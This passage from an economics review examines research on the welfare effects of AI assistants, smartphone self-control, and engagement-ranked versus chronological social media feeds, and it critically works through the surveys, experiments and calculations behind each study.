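The median WTA is the sum that half of users would accept, which the formula puts at e^(−α/β). It came to $11.48 a month.

The researchers calculate the mean by adding up the share of users who would still refuse at each dollar amount from zero to $500, which gives the area under the curve of refusals. A user whose WTA is $30 refuses the first 30 dollar amounts and so adds 30 to the sum. The area, averaged over users, therefore equals the mean, which was $124.50.

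The mean is nearly eleven times the median because a minority of users would want a lot of money to give the tools up. If five users valued the tools at $1, $5, $11, $100 and $500 a month, their median would be $11 and their mean about $123, with the last person accounting for 81% of the total. The true mean may be higher than the reported one, because 12% of respondents refused even $500 and the calculation counts no value above that amount.

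The total for the country is the mean multiplied by the number of adult users and by twelve months:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion a year

If every user were like the median user, the same calculation would give about $16 billion. The larger figure is the right measure of total consumer surplus if the answers are accurate, but it depends heavily on people who refused large sums that nobody was going to pay them. A respondent may refuse a hypothetical $200 but accept it in cash. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this bias and argue that it should be similar from one survey to the next, so that changes are more informative than levels. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the mean rose from $98 to $124.50 and the median from $3.39 to $11.48.

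Regular users gave the highest valuations, with a median about $37 a month above that of infrequent users. We would expect this if people use the tools because they benefit from them. But someone who depended on an assistant in ways they regretted would also use it often and demand a lot of money to stop, so willingness to accept (WTA) measured this way doesn't distinguish benefit from regretted dependence.

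### Two weeks without an AI assistant

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which covers both phones and computers. They relied on participants' own reports for the use of other assistants on phones. Of those who completed the final survey, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully.

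About 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than company. Two weeks without it still reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD compared with the control group. Participants also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact, and some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. When the researchers asked how their social lives had changed, 42% of the answers described improvement, about as many described little or no change, and 9% described mixed or worse experiences. Working hours did not change detectably.

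The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state, but the experiment was too small to detect an effect the size of Facebook's, so this result does not show that ChatGPT differs from Facebook. They planned their sample to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD. Their estimate for two weeks after the experiment was an improvement of 0.076 SD, which is larger than the 0.060 SD for leaving Facebook but well within the range that chance produces.

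To enter the experiment, participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, or about $173 a month. Four of the five imaginary users would have qualified, but the one who wanted $500 would not. The experiment therefore excludes the people who account for most of the $172 billion. They might lose the most from giving up AI, or they might be the most dependent on it and gain the most. The results for everyone else do not show which.

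Many participants also left before the end. In the fourteen-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day control group. Money may explain the gap, since the fourteen-day group could earn an $80 bonus for complying and the control group only $5.71. Zhao and colleagues adjust for the missing answers, assuming that their data can account for who left. For a rough check, suppose the groups lost similar people apart from the extra 12 percentage points who left the control group. Those extra people would have to be about 0.7 SD less lonely than the controls who stayed for dropout to explain the whole effect, which seems unlikely. But a difference of less than 0.1 SD would make the result statistically insignificant, and that is quite possible.

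The effect on loneliness was larger two weeks after the experiment, at 0.16 SD, but only about 70% of the original participants answered that survey. Dropout was again uneven, as 76% of the fourteen-day group remained, compared with 66% of the control group. Loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but the number of minutes they spent on it each day made no difference.

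### Why people can value a product and feel better without it

People can have a high WTA for a product even if giving it up hardly changes their mood. In the 2020 data on Facebook and Instagram users, people earning $50,000 to $100,000 scored 0.16 SD higher on emotional state than people earning less. Suppose the average incomes of the two groups differ by $40,000 and the money causes the whole difference in mood. A product worth $55 every four weeks is worth about $715 a year, and that much money would improve emotional state by about 0.003 SD. Most of these experiments would not detect an effect even ten times that size. It is harder to explain why people feel better after giving up something they value.

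People who use these products may be getting something that the scales don't measure, even if it partly worsens their mood. The people who left Facebook in 2018 knew less about the news, a loss that questions about happiness wouldn't detect. Users may resemble the participants in the imagined experiment on war news who would rather be sad and informed. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues recorded how long people worked but not how much they got done, which was the main reason their participants used ChatGPT.

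Allcott and colleagues found that people who had spent four weeks off Facebook valued it less afterwards and went on using it less. This suggests that the time away taught them something about what they were trading. The researchers conclude that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus.

Network effects explain why people who would be glad to see a platform disappear still ask for money to leave it, but not why leaving on their own improves their mood. In the TikTok table, being the only one to leave is the worst of the four outcomes, and deactivation experiments put people in roughly that position. The results may differ because the students differ from the adults in the Facebook experiment, because TikTok differs from Facebook, or because the students overestimated how much they would miss. Bursztyn and colleagues allow that the fear of exclusion could be either accurate or a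 misperception.

The effects of a whole group leaving are harder to observe. The closest evidence comes from the opposite event, Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, when whole campuses gained access together. As Allcott and colleagues report, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin estimated that it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD. That is somewhat larger than the 0.060 SD improvement among adults who left individually in 2020, which is consistent with the trap. But Facebook had no news feed at first, and the difference could easily be chance. People's alternatives also appear to change when others leave with them. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and Jiménez-Durán found that people value other social apps substantially more if TikTok is banned for everyone than if they give it up alone.

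Quitting an AI assistant doesn't shut a user out of a circle of friends, so this kind of trap should matter less for assistants than for social media. But if people ask their colleagues fewer questions because they can ask ChatGPT, the colleagues lose those conversations too. The amount a user would accept to give up ChatGPT (their WTA) would not include that loss.

This leaves misprediction and habit, and the lower valuations after a month off Facebook fit both. People may have expected to miss it more than they did, or they may have valued it partly because they were used to it, and the month off weakened the habit. There is also independent evidence of habit. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who were paid to cut their social media use for three weeks still used it 8% less than the control group six weeks after the payments ended. Habits can be good for people, but they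 do harm when they build on use that people would not have chosen in advance.

The same researchers estimate that this unwanted use costs the average person $4.62 over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across the United States. They compare this with estimates that a single platform generates between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, and conclude that people can overuse a product and still benefit from it. That conclusion follows from the estimates, but the surplus figures assume that people know what life without the platform is like and would not prefer that everyone left.

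Researchers could separate misprediction from habit by asking people for their price again several months after they return to the product. The price should stay low if people had learned that they missed the product less than expected, but climb again if they had only lost the habit and it returned. For ChatGPT, it isn't clear that two weeks away weakens the habit at all. Participants in the fourteen-day group said they were using it less two weeks later, but among the 326 people who shared their records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly.

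## How much of people's use would they not choose in advance?

Someone may want to keep Instagram but spend half an hour less on it each day. Deactivation experiments can't isolate that half hour, because they take away the time people value along with the time they regret. Researchers instead compare how much people use a product with how much they would have chosen in advance. Economists call using more than that a self-control problem.

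The simplest method is to ask people. In spring 2020, Allcott and colleagues asked 1,933 American adults whether they had used their smartphones too much, too little or the right amount over the previous three weeks, and how much they would ideally have changed their use. About 42% were content, and almost nobody wanted more. The rest would have cut their use by 34% on average, or about a fifth across the whole sample. Telling a researcher that you would like to use your phone less takes no effort, so the same people also took part in a field experiment that tested whether they would act on the wish.

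### Paying people to use less

The researchers recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not mention phones. Each participant installed an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

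A computer chose a quarter of the participants to be offered $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of the six apps over 20 days, up to $150. This comes to $2.50 for each hour given up. The payments tested for habit formation, in which using a product now increases the desire to use it later. Without habit formation, people should return to their old level of use as soon as the payments stop.

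While the payments lasted, the bonus group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a reduction of 39%. The gap was 19 minutes in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes, or about 8%, in the three weeks after that.

Participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. Anyone who took habit into account should have started cutting back early, to make the paid weeks easier. Participants cut back by only 5 minutes a day, mostly just after the announcement. Yet they correctly predicted that the bonus's effect on their use would outlast the payments. They seem to have known about the habit without acting on that knowledge.

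### Letting people limit themselves

The computer separately gave 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on any app. This is a commitment device, a restriction that people place on their own future behavior. A new limit took effect the next day, so people chose it before they faced the temptation. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some participants could extend the limit immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all.

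Participants weren't paid to set limits, and people who always stop when they planned to don't need them, so the researchers took use of the limit-setting tool as evidence of self-control problems. About 89% of those offered the tool set a limit below their previous use at some point, and 78% still had one in the final three weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

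| Effect compared with the control group | Payments | Optional limits |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use of the six apps | −56 minutes (39%) | −22 minutes (16%) |
| Daily use of other phone apps | no clear change | +12 minutes |
| Further cut in phone use that people wanted | 9 points smaller | 5 points smaller |
| Subjective well-being | +0.09 SD | +0.04 SD |

The effects on well-being are small. The effect of limits could easily be due to chance, and the effect of payments is not statistically significant at the 5% level once the researchers correct for the number of outcomes they tested. Participants mainly reported better concentration and less distraction, with no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. They also reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone longer than intended. Both treatments improved the researchers' combined index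 of these outcomes two to three times as much for people who had most wanted to cut back as for the others.

### How the model reaches 31 percent

The limits cut use by 16%, but Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of it. The difference comes from habit. Their model describes the level at which a person's use settles when the apps are free:

long-run use = (*ξ* + *γ*) / (*b* − *ζρ*/(1 − *ρ*))

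*γ* is temptation, the extra pull that an hour on the apps has in the moment but did not have when the person was planning. *ξ* covers everything else that makes the apps attractive. *b* is how many dollars the price of an hour would have to rise to cut use by an hour a day. For habit, *ρ* is the share of past use that still counts three weeks later, and *ζ* is how strongly past use raises the value of further use. The numbers come from the experiment in four steps.

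1. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 55.9 minutes, or 0.93 hours, a day. So *b* = 2.50/0.93 ≈ 2.68.
2. In their first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. A price with the same effect would be 2.68 × 24.3/60 ≈ $1.09 an hour, which is the estimate of *γ*.
3. The effect of the payments faded from 55.9 minutes to 19.2 and then 12.3. This gives *ρ* = 12.3/19.2 − 19.2/55.9 ≈ 0.3 and *ζ* = 2.68 × 19.2/(0.3 × 55.9) ≈ 3.1.
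4. Removing temptation means setting *γ* to zero. Use then falls by 1.09/(2.68 − 3.1 × 0.3/0.7) ≈ 0.8 hours, or 48 minutes, which is 31% of 153.

Without habit, the denominator would be 2.68 and use would fall by only 24 minutes. Habit doubles the effect because using the apps less this month makes it easier to use them less next month.

However, nobody observed the full 48 minutes. The model predicts that the effect of the limits will grow as the habit weakens, but the effect shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. The researchers suggest that people lost some motivation, or that habit responds differently to limits than to prices. Only the 16% was measured, since the 31% is a forecast of what would happen if temptation disappeared for good.

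The forecast could also be too low. It assumes that the limits removed all temptation, but many participants could extend them. If participants had kept strictly to their limits, their phone use would have fallen by 53 minutes a day. Other estimates of temptation from the same experiment range from about $1 to $3 an hour, so $1.09 is near the bottom.

### What the unwanted use costs

The first minute beyond what a person planned costs almost nothing, because it is worth nearly as much as whatever else they would have done. The last is worth less than the alternative, by a rate of $1.09 an hour. The average loss is half that rate, so over 24.3 minutes it comes to:

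½ × $1.09 × 24.3/60 ≈ $0.22 a day, or $4.62 over three weeks

This is close to the $4.20 that participants would give up to keep the limits. A year contains 52/3 three-week periods, and Allcott and colleagues apply the loss to an estimated 254 million American social media users:

$4.62 × 52/3 × 254 million ≈ $20.3 billion a year

The loss is about $80 per user, which the researchers consider compatible with a substantial net benefit. It is small for such a large share of use because the extra time is not worth much to users either way. Participants gave up 39% of their use when offered $2.50 an hour.

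The calculation uses the 24 minutes rather than the 48 because the experiment could not show whether a lasting habit is good or bad for people. It also treats everyone as average, although estimated overuse is under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. In the model, someone with twice the temptation wastes twice as many minutes and loses twice as much on each, so their total loss is four times as large. If half of users had no self-control problem and the other half had twice the average temptation, the average loss would be $9.24 instead of $4.62. Differences between people therefore make the true total higher than $20 billion, if the rest of the model is right.

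### How far the result carries

The participants were volunteers who were younger and more educated than American adults. When the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the population, the estimated effect of self-control problems rose. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as the volunteers' greater willingness to let researchers record their phone use.

The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more than before. This may matter less than it seems, because participants gave similar answers about their ideal use when the researchers also asked about 2019.

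Guidance made a larger difference. The surveys asked participants what limits they wanted and encouraged them to set those limits on the spot. Only 5% of the people who completed the first survey were already using an app to limit their phone use. Acland and Chow (2025), in *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, offered voluntary limits to players of an online game, and about 25% used them. The 89% is therefore a poor guide to how many people would use a tool they had to find in a settings menu. But guidance helps if the aim is to learn what people want, since many may never have looked for such a tool. The limits were still working six weeks after the last survey, so politeness toward the researchers is unlikely to explain them.

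People can also be wrong about how much restraint they need. In *Too much commitment?*, Ek and Samahita (2023) gave participants a tedious task alongside tempting YouTube videos and let them pay for a chance to have the videos removed. Some who paid still had the videos available, so the researchers could compare what people paid with what temptation actually cost them. A significant share had overestimated how much they needed the videos removed. A limit that someone sets the day before is therefore good evidence of their plan, but the plan may be stricter than they need.

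The six apps did not include TikTok, and short video has spread across most platforms since 2020. Bao (2026), in *Just One More Clip*, gives a reason to expect short video to cause worse self-control problems. Suppose each minute of video is worth −1 to a viewer, but at any moment the next two minutes each carry an added temptation of 3. A ten-minute video scores −10 + 6 = −4, so the viewer skips it. A one-minute clip scores −1 + 3 = 2, so the viewer watches it, intending to stop after two. By then the next two clips are tempting, so the viewer keeps watching.

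Bao tests the idea on purchase records from 11,512 American viewers of a drama in 80 one-minute episodes. Bao estimates that withdrawing the smallest package of episodes, which costs $4.99, would leave the average viewer 46 cents better off. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the records, with no random assignment. Bao also extrapolates to TikTok and estimates a loss of $10.2 billion a month, but an app that sells drama by the episode is too different from TikTok for that figure to be very reliable.

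### Newer tests of limits and delays

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports an experiment with 269 Danish volunteers aged 13 to 17. Their phones recorded two weeks of ordinary use, then four weeks with an obstacle to using social media. One group had to wait six seconds each time they opened a social media app and then confirm that they still wanted it. Another had to say how long they planned to stay. Use fell by 36% in the first group and 31% in the second. TikTok use in the first group fell by 51 minutes a day.

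These figures compare each group with its own earlier use, and every group faced some obstacle. But a third group, who answered questions about their motives and feelings at every fifth opening, barely changed, so the season or the school calendar probably doesn't explain the drops in use. The teenagers gave up about an hour a day but were just as satisfied with social media and felt no less connected to others. Their well-being did not improve. That hour seems to have been worth little to them, as the model with two selves would predict for time spent stuck in a feed.

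Nesi's *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes ten experiments by Silverman, Srna and Etkin in which limits usually made no difference or increased the time people spent. In one, nearly 300 adults used TikTok for two days, then set a limit with its built-in tool and used it for two more. Most of those who chose the most popular limit, 60 minutes, had been using TikTok for much less. People appear to treat a generous limit as time they are allowed to use up. Only the 29% who chose the lowest option, 40 minutes, cut their use. TikTok's tool also shows a reminder that users can ignore, whereas the limit in the 2020 experiment closed the app. Stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, according to *SwitchTube* (2026), but users of one such tool tended to start with difficult restrictions and gradually move to easier ones.

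Who chooses the limit also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* reports four studies in which researchers told randomly chosen young adults to keep to 30 or 60 minutes a day. In the first three, only 10% of those with a time limit stayed under 30 minutes a day in even one week. Well-being did not improve in any of the four studies, but so few people complied that the studies can't show the effect of actually cutting back.

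Allcott and colleagues varied how long participants had to wait before they could extend a limit, but have not yet published a comparison of those delays. If temptation passes quickly, a two-minute delay should restrain people almost as well as a limit they can't extend, while still letting them continue when they have a good reason.

### AI assistants

Nobody appears to have run either of the 2020 treatments on users of AI assistants. Zhao and colleagues paid people to stop using AI assistants altogether, which can't show how much of their use they would have chosen in advance. The closest work concerns small obstacles within a conversation. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists earlier such designs, including one that withholds a model's suggestion for 30 seconds so users can form their own hypothesis first.

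Limiting daily minutes may be the wrong approach for an assistant. A student could be glad she spent an hour having calculus explained to her but regret the two minutes in which the assistant wrote her essay. A commitment device for her would restrict the kind of help rather than the time. For example, she could decide on Sunday that for the rest of the week the assistant will comment on her drafts but not write them, and researchers could record how often she tries to lift the restriction.

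## Do feeds ranked by engagement show people what they say they want?

A time limit changes how long someone spends in a feed but not which posts appear there. To test the selection of posts, researchers can show people what a ranking algorithm chose for them and ask whether they want to see such posts. Their answers are stated preferences, which may not be fully reliable but don't depend on what they clicked.

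Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested Twitter's algorithm this way in February 2023, before the platform became X (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025).

### Two feeds for each person

The participants were 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. Each installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, while an overlay hid the page so that nobody saw the tweets early. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts each participant followed. The first list is the engagement feed, because Twitter ranked mainly by predicted engagement, and the second is the chronological feed.

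The two lists had 2.35 tweets in common on average, which left about 18 for each person to rate. The survey showed these tweets in random order. For each one, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. A "yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. They also rated, from 0 to 4, how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was about a political or social issue, they said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it changed how they felt about people on the left and right. People could take part up to four times, and the final data contain 1,730 pairs of feeds.

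Comparing the lists for the same person separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of which accounts that person follows. Earlier research found that angry tweets attract more engagement, but that could happen without an algorithm if many users follow angry people.

This was not a field experiment, because nobody used a changed feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) called it a randomized experiment in their preprint, but the published version, which has the same title, calls it an algorithmic audit. "Audit" is more accurate because the researchers randomized only the order of the tweets. The main estimates are the same in both versions.

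### What the ratings showed

The averages below come from the preprint's supplement.

| Outcome | Chronological feed | Engagement feed | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants tweets like this, all tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Wants tweets like this, political tweets only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expressed (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
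| Happiness the reader felt (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
| Tweets hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, a difference equivalent to about one answer in every 40 to 50 changing from "indifferent" to "yes". In Twitter's internal experiments, the same algorithm had increased the time people spent on the platform compared with a chronological feed. That extra time came with very little extra satisfaction, at least by this measure.

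Users liked the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by the equivalent of one answer in every 15 to 20. The algorithm's overall advantage must therefore have come from non-political tweets. Its political tweets still scored 0.47 on a scale where zero means indifference, so users answered "yes" much more often than "no".

The largest effect was on anger. In the engagement feed, 62% of political tweets expressed at least slight anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. The tweets the algorithm chose also made readers feel worse about the other political side, by 0.17 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because they assumed a company would keep an algorithm that made people want to come back. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

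These effects can't be compared with the smaller gain of 0.06 SD in emotional state from leaving Facebook, because the audit measured reactions to single tweets seconds after users read them. Its standard deviation measures how much average ratings differ between users, which is fairly little, so the effect of 0.47 SD on expressed anger is about a fifth of a point on the scale from 0 to 4.

The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. Rating 18 tweets in half an hour is unlike scrolling past them, although the results were similar when the researchers counted only the first five tweets in each feed.

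Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous autumn, may also have affected the results. His tweets appeared 1,387 times in the participants' engagement feeds and 151 times in their chronological feeds, by far the biggest increase for any account. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had changed its code to promote his tweets, which he denied. If the report was right, the audit partly measured the owner's preference rather than the effect of ranking by engagement.

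### Why replies may pull a feed away from its users

It is not obvious why a feed ranked by engagement should suit people less, since they follow accounts that suit them and the algorithm learns from what they do. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause in the different kinds of engagement.

Researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and asked about their basic values, such as caring for others, tradition and personal success. A language model then labeled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. For each person, the researchers ranked the values by how important they were to that person and by how often they appeared in the posts, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match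 perfectly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

People tended to follow accounts that shared their values, with a correlation of 0.30. But the algorithm shows only some of those accounts' posts, and the values it made more prominent had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own. That correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, it was slightly positive for Republicans.

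Likes and reposts don't seem to explain why feeds fail to match people's stated values, but replies might. The posts that participants liked or reposted over the following day matched their values reasonably well (correlations of 0.22 to 0.41), but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X weights a reply much more heavily than a like when it ranks posts. A person who likes ten posts they agree with and argues with one they detest may therefore be shown more of what they detest.

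Epstein and colleagues say this explanation is untested, and they have little data on replies. They recorded 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, probably including fewer than 100 replies. An experiment could test the explanation by setting the points for a reply to zero for randomly chosen users and checking whether their feeds moved closer to their values.

A mismatch between a user's values and their feed is also weaker evidence of a bad feed than the user saying "no" to a particular tweet. Someone who cares deeply about tradition may open X to watch football highlights, and a feed full of highlights would serve that person well.

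### Ranking by stated preferences

A platform could rank posts by what people say they want instead of by engagement. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed using their existing ratings. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, sorted them by the person's answer to the question about wanting similar tweets, and kept the top ten. They broke ties at random.

Suppose a woman rates 18 tweets and answers "yes" to 12, "indifferent" to 3 and "no" to 3. Her average is 0.5, about the same as in the study. Her new feed is 10 tweets chosen at random from the 12 she said yes to. She is bound to rate this feed highly because the researchers built it from her ratings, so the other changes in her feed are more informative.

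Tweets in the simulated feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those in the engagement feed, and readers' own emotions differed in the same way. The simulated feed was also less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. The researchers found no evidence that the simulated feed was better than the engagement feed at improving how readers felt about the two sides.

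In Twitter's engagement feed, 16% of political tweets came from the other side, compared with 11% in the chronological feed. For left-leaning users, the engagement feed doubled the share from 8% to 16%, while for right-leaning users it was 21% in both feeds. So the algorithm did not limit people to views they agreed with, but the opposing tweets it showed them were often angry.

Users said they didn't want those tweets, so by their stated preferences they are better off without them. But losing the tweets hurts users who would, on reflection, want to know what the other side thinks. It may also hurt everyone else, since a democracy works badly if voters know their opponents only through their friends' complaints. A measure of each user's own welfare would not include any such harm to others.

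The simulation may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers had few tweets to choose from. The engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. A platform with millions of posts might find some from the other side that users would welcome. But the simulation also overstates how well a platform could rank posts by users' ratings. The researchers knew how each person had rated every tweet, whereas a platform would have to predict ratings for posts the person had not yet seen, and it collects far fewer survey answers than clicks.

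Ties between tweets offer a partial solution. If a user says yes to 12 tweets and the feed shows ten, any ten of them will satisfy her equally by this measure, so the platform can leave out two that attack the other party. When Milli and colleagues broke ties this way, the feed met users' stated preferences just as well, contained much less hostility and did not increase the share of tweets from the user's own side. This works only because a three-point scale produces so many ties. On a scale from 0 to 100, the user might rate one of the attacks highest.

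### When people build a feed themselves

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) did not find the narrowing effect. The study asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build a news feed from 15 real Facebook posts. Each participant picked one of three fictional people (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative), explained which values that person's ideal feed should reflect, and then selected and ordered the posts for that person.

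The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top and had a similar mix of left-wing and right-wing sources. They differed from the engagement ranking more than randomly ordered feeds did. Kim and colleagues conclude that ranking by stated preferences does not have to create echo chambers.

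The evidence for that conclusion is much weaker than the evidence from Twitter. The researchers chose the 15 posts to cover a range of political views, so a feed drawn from them would tend to be mixed. Participants also explained their choices to an interviewer, which gave them a reason to appear fair-minded. The engagement ranking was the same for everyone, whereas real platforms personalize their feeds.

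The study also can't show how common the gap between wishes and behavior is, because the researchers kept only people who had one. In an earlier survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in their ideal feed. The researchers counted people as having a gap if they had engaged with low-quality news but gave it no more than one coin. But a person who spread ten coins evenly over eight posts would give most posts one coin, so someone with no strong preference could be counted as having a gap.

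The two results are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. A Twitter user who is asked whether they want more tweets like the one in front of them may reject every irritating tweet from the other side. A person designing a whole feed can decide, before seeing any posts, that it should include some opposing views. Many people may hold both preferences. Researchers could find out by asking the same people to rate posts one at a time and then to build their own feed from them. If the feeds people build are more varied than the feeds their ratings would produce, a platform that adds up ratings of single posts will miss something its users want.

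### Ideal and actual preferences

Simulating a feed also can't show how people would respond to receiving it. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues gave people real recommendations, though only one each, in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023).

Researchers first asked 898 people to rate how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They used these ratings to train models that predicted both preferences for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42. They then recruited 6,488 new participants, who reacted to the 42 articles, and randomly assigned each of them to receive the article they were predicted to most want to read, the one they were predicted to most ideally want to read, or one chosen at random. Models of actual preferences tended to favor a story about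 a celebrity paternity scandal, for example, while models of ideal preferences tended to favor an article with personal finance tips.

Participants had to either accept the recommended article or let the researchers pick one of the ten at random, and accepting counted as a click. Everyone then read the recommended article, including those who had turned it down, so the ratings do not come only from people who wanted to read it.

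Both models picked the same article for many people. The table covers the 2,504 participants for whom the choices differed. The figures are averages on seven-point scales, except in the first and last rows.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed the article | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
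| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People were more likely to accept the article they actually wanted, and they enjoyed it more, but they were less likely to think it had done them any good. Their considered judgment therefore conflicted with both their engagement and their feelings. Anyone who equates welfare with pleasure should prefer the system that recommends what people actually want.

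The random articles did worse than both kinds of recommendation on every outcome. People's actual and ideal preferences overlap a good deal, so by their own account, even a system that predicts what will tempt them serves them better than random selection.

Khambatta and colleagues suggest that companies could benefit from recommending what people ideally want, but the support for this is modest. Participants said how much they would pay for the service, but they didn't actually have to pay. They also said how likely they were to use it again, which is weaker evidence than whether they return, and the difference on that question was less than a fifth of a point. Participants gave their ratings right after reading, and they may have called an article on personal finance useful because they felt they should. The researchers could have tested whether the articles had a lasting effect by asking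 a month later whether anyone had, for example, opened a savings account.

The comparison also depends on what happens to people who decline a recommendation, whom Anwar and colleagues' model of temptation takes into account. As a rough calculation, suppose that 1 on the "better off" scale means no benefit. The actual-preference article then provides 2.20 points of benefit to the 52% of people who accept it, or 1.14 points per recommendation. The ideal-preference article provides 2.91 points to 40%, or 1.16 per recommendation. The two are almost equal if the people who decline gain nothing. The ideal-preference system is clearly ahead only if those people do something worthwhile instead, such as sleeping.

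### What happens when people switch to a chronological feed

Platforms have rarely let outsiders test a feed ranked by stated preferences on real users for weeks. Researchers have more often tested the simplest alternative, turning the ranking off. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election campaign. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. Over three months, the change had no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or other key political attitudes.

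Under the model with two selves, the drop in use could mean that people were better or worse off. A person might leave a chronological feed early because nothing tempts them to keep scrolling or because they can't find anything good.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured well-being as well as use. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned users to one of these feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Some users had to switch feeds and others kept the one they already used, so the experiment separately tests the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

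| Effect of switching | Chronological to algorithmic | Algorithmic to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, from survey answers | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Well-being | no significant change | no significant change |

Turning the algorithm on made people use X more without noticeably changing how satisfied they were with life. Turning it off probably didn't produce an improvement as large as the 0.06 SD from leaving Facebook. Far fewer people started on the chronological feed, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of turning the algorithm on. Life satisfaction is also a crude measure of a feed, because somebody could find X much more irritating and still be just as satisfied with their life as a whole.

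The two groups may also respond differently because they contain different kinds of people. When the study began, about 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed, X's default. The other 24% had switched away from it, and they may dislike algorithms more than most users do.

### Why chronological order is only a baseline

Chronological order is also a ranking rule, and it favors whoever posts most, so a feed that departs from it does not necessarily harm users. The news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds that Milli and colleagues collected and only 14 times in the engagement feeds. In a chronological feed, a man who follows Reuters and his sister may see a dozen headlines and miss the one photo she posts that week, though he never chose those proportions.

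A chronological feed doesn't reliably contain less political, untrustworthy or uncivil content than an algorithmic one. On Facebook and Instagram, Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed had more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, although on Facebook it had less incivility. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that it had slightly less political content. The effect of turning off the ranking therefore depends on the platform and on what its algorithm had been promoting or demoting.

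Chronological order gives outsiders a fixed baseline that they can reproduce without the company's help. Comparing a feed with it shows what the ranking adds to a plain list of recent posts from the accounts a person follows. An engagement feed could beat this baseline and still be much worse than the best feed available. The audit's +0.06 SD is compatible with this, since the simulated feed shows that users could have had a selection they liked better even from the same twenty tweets.

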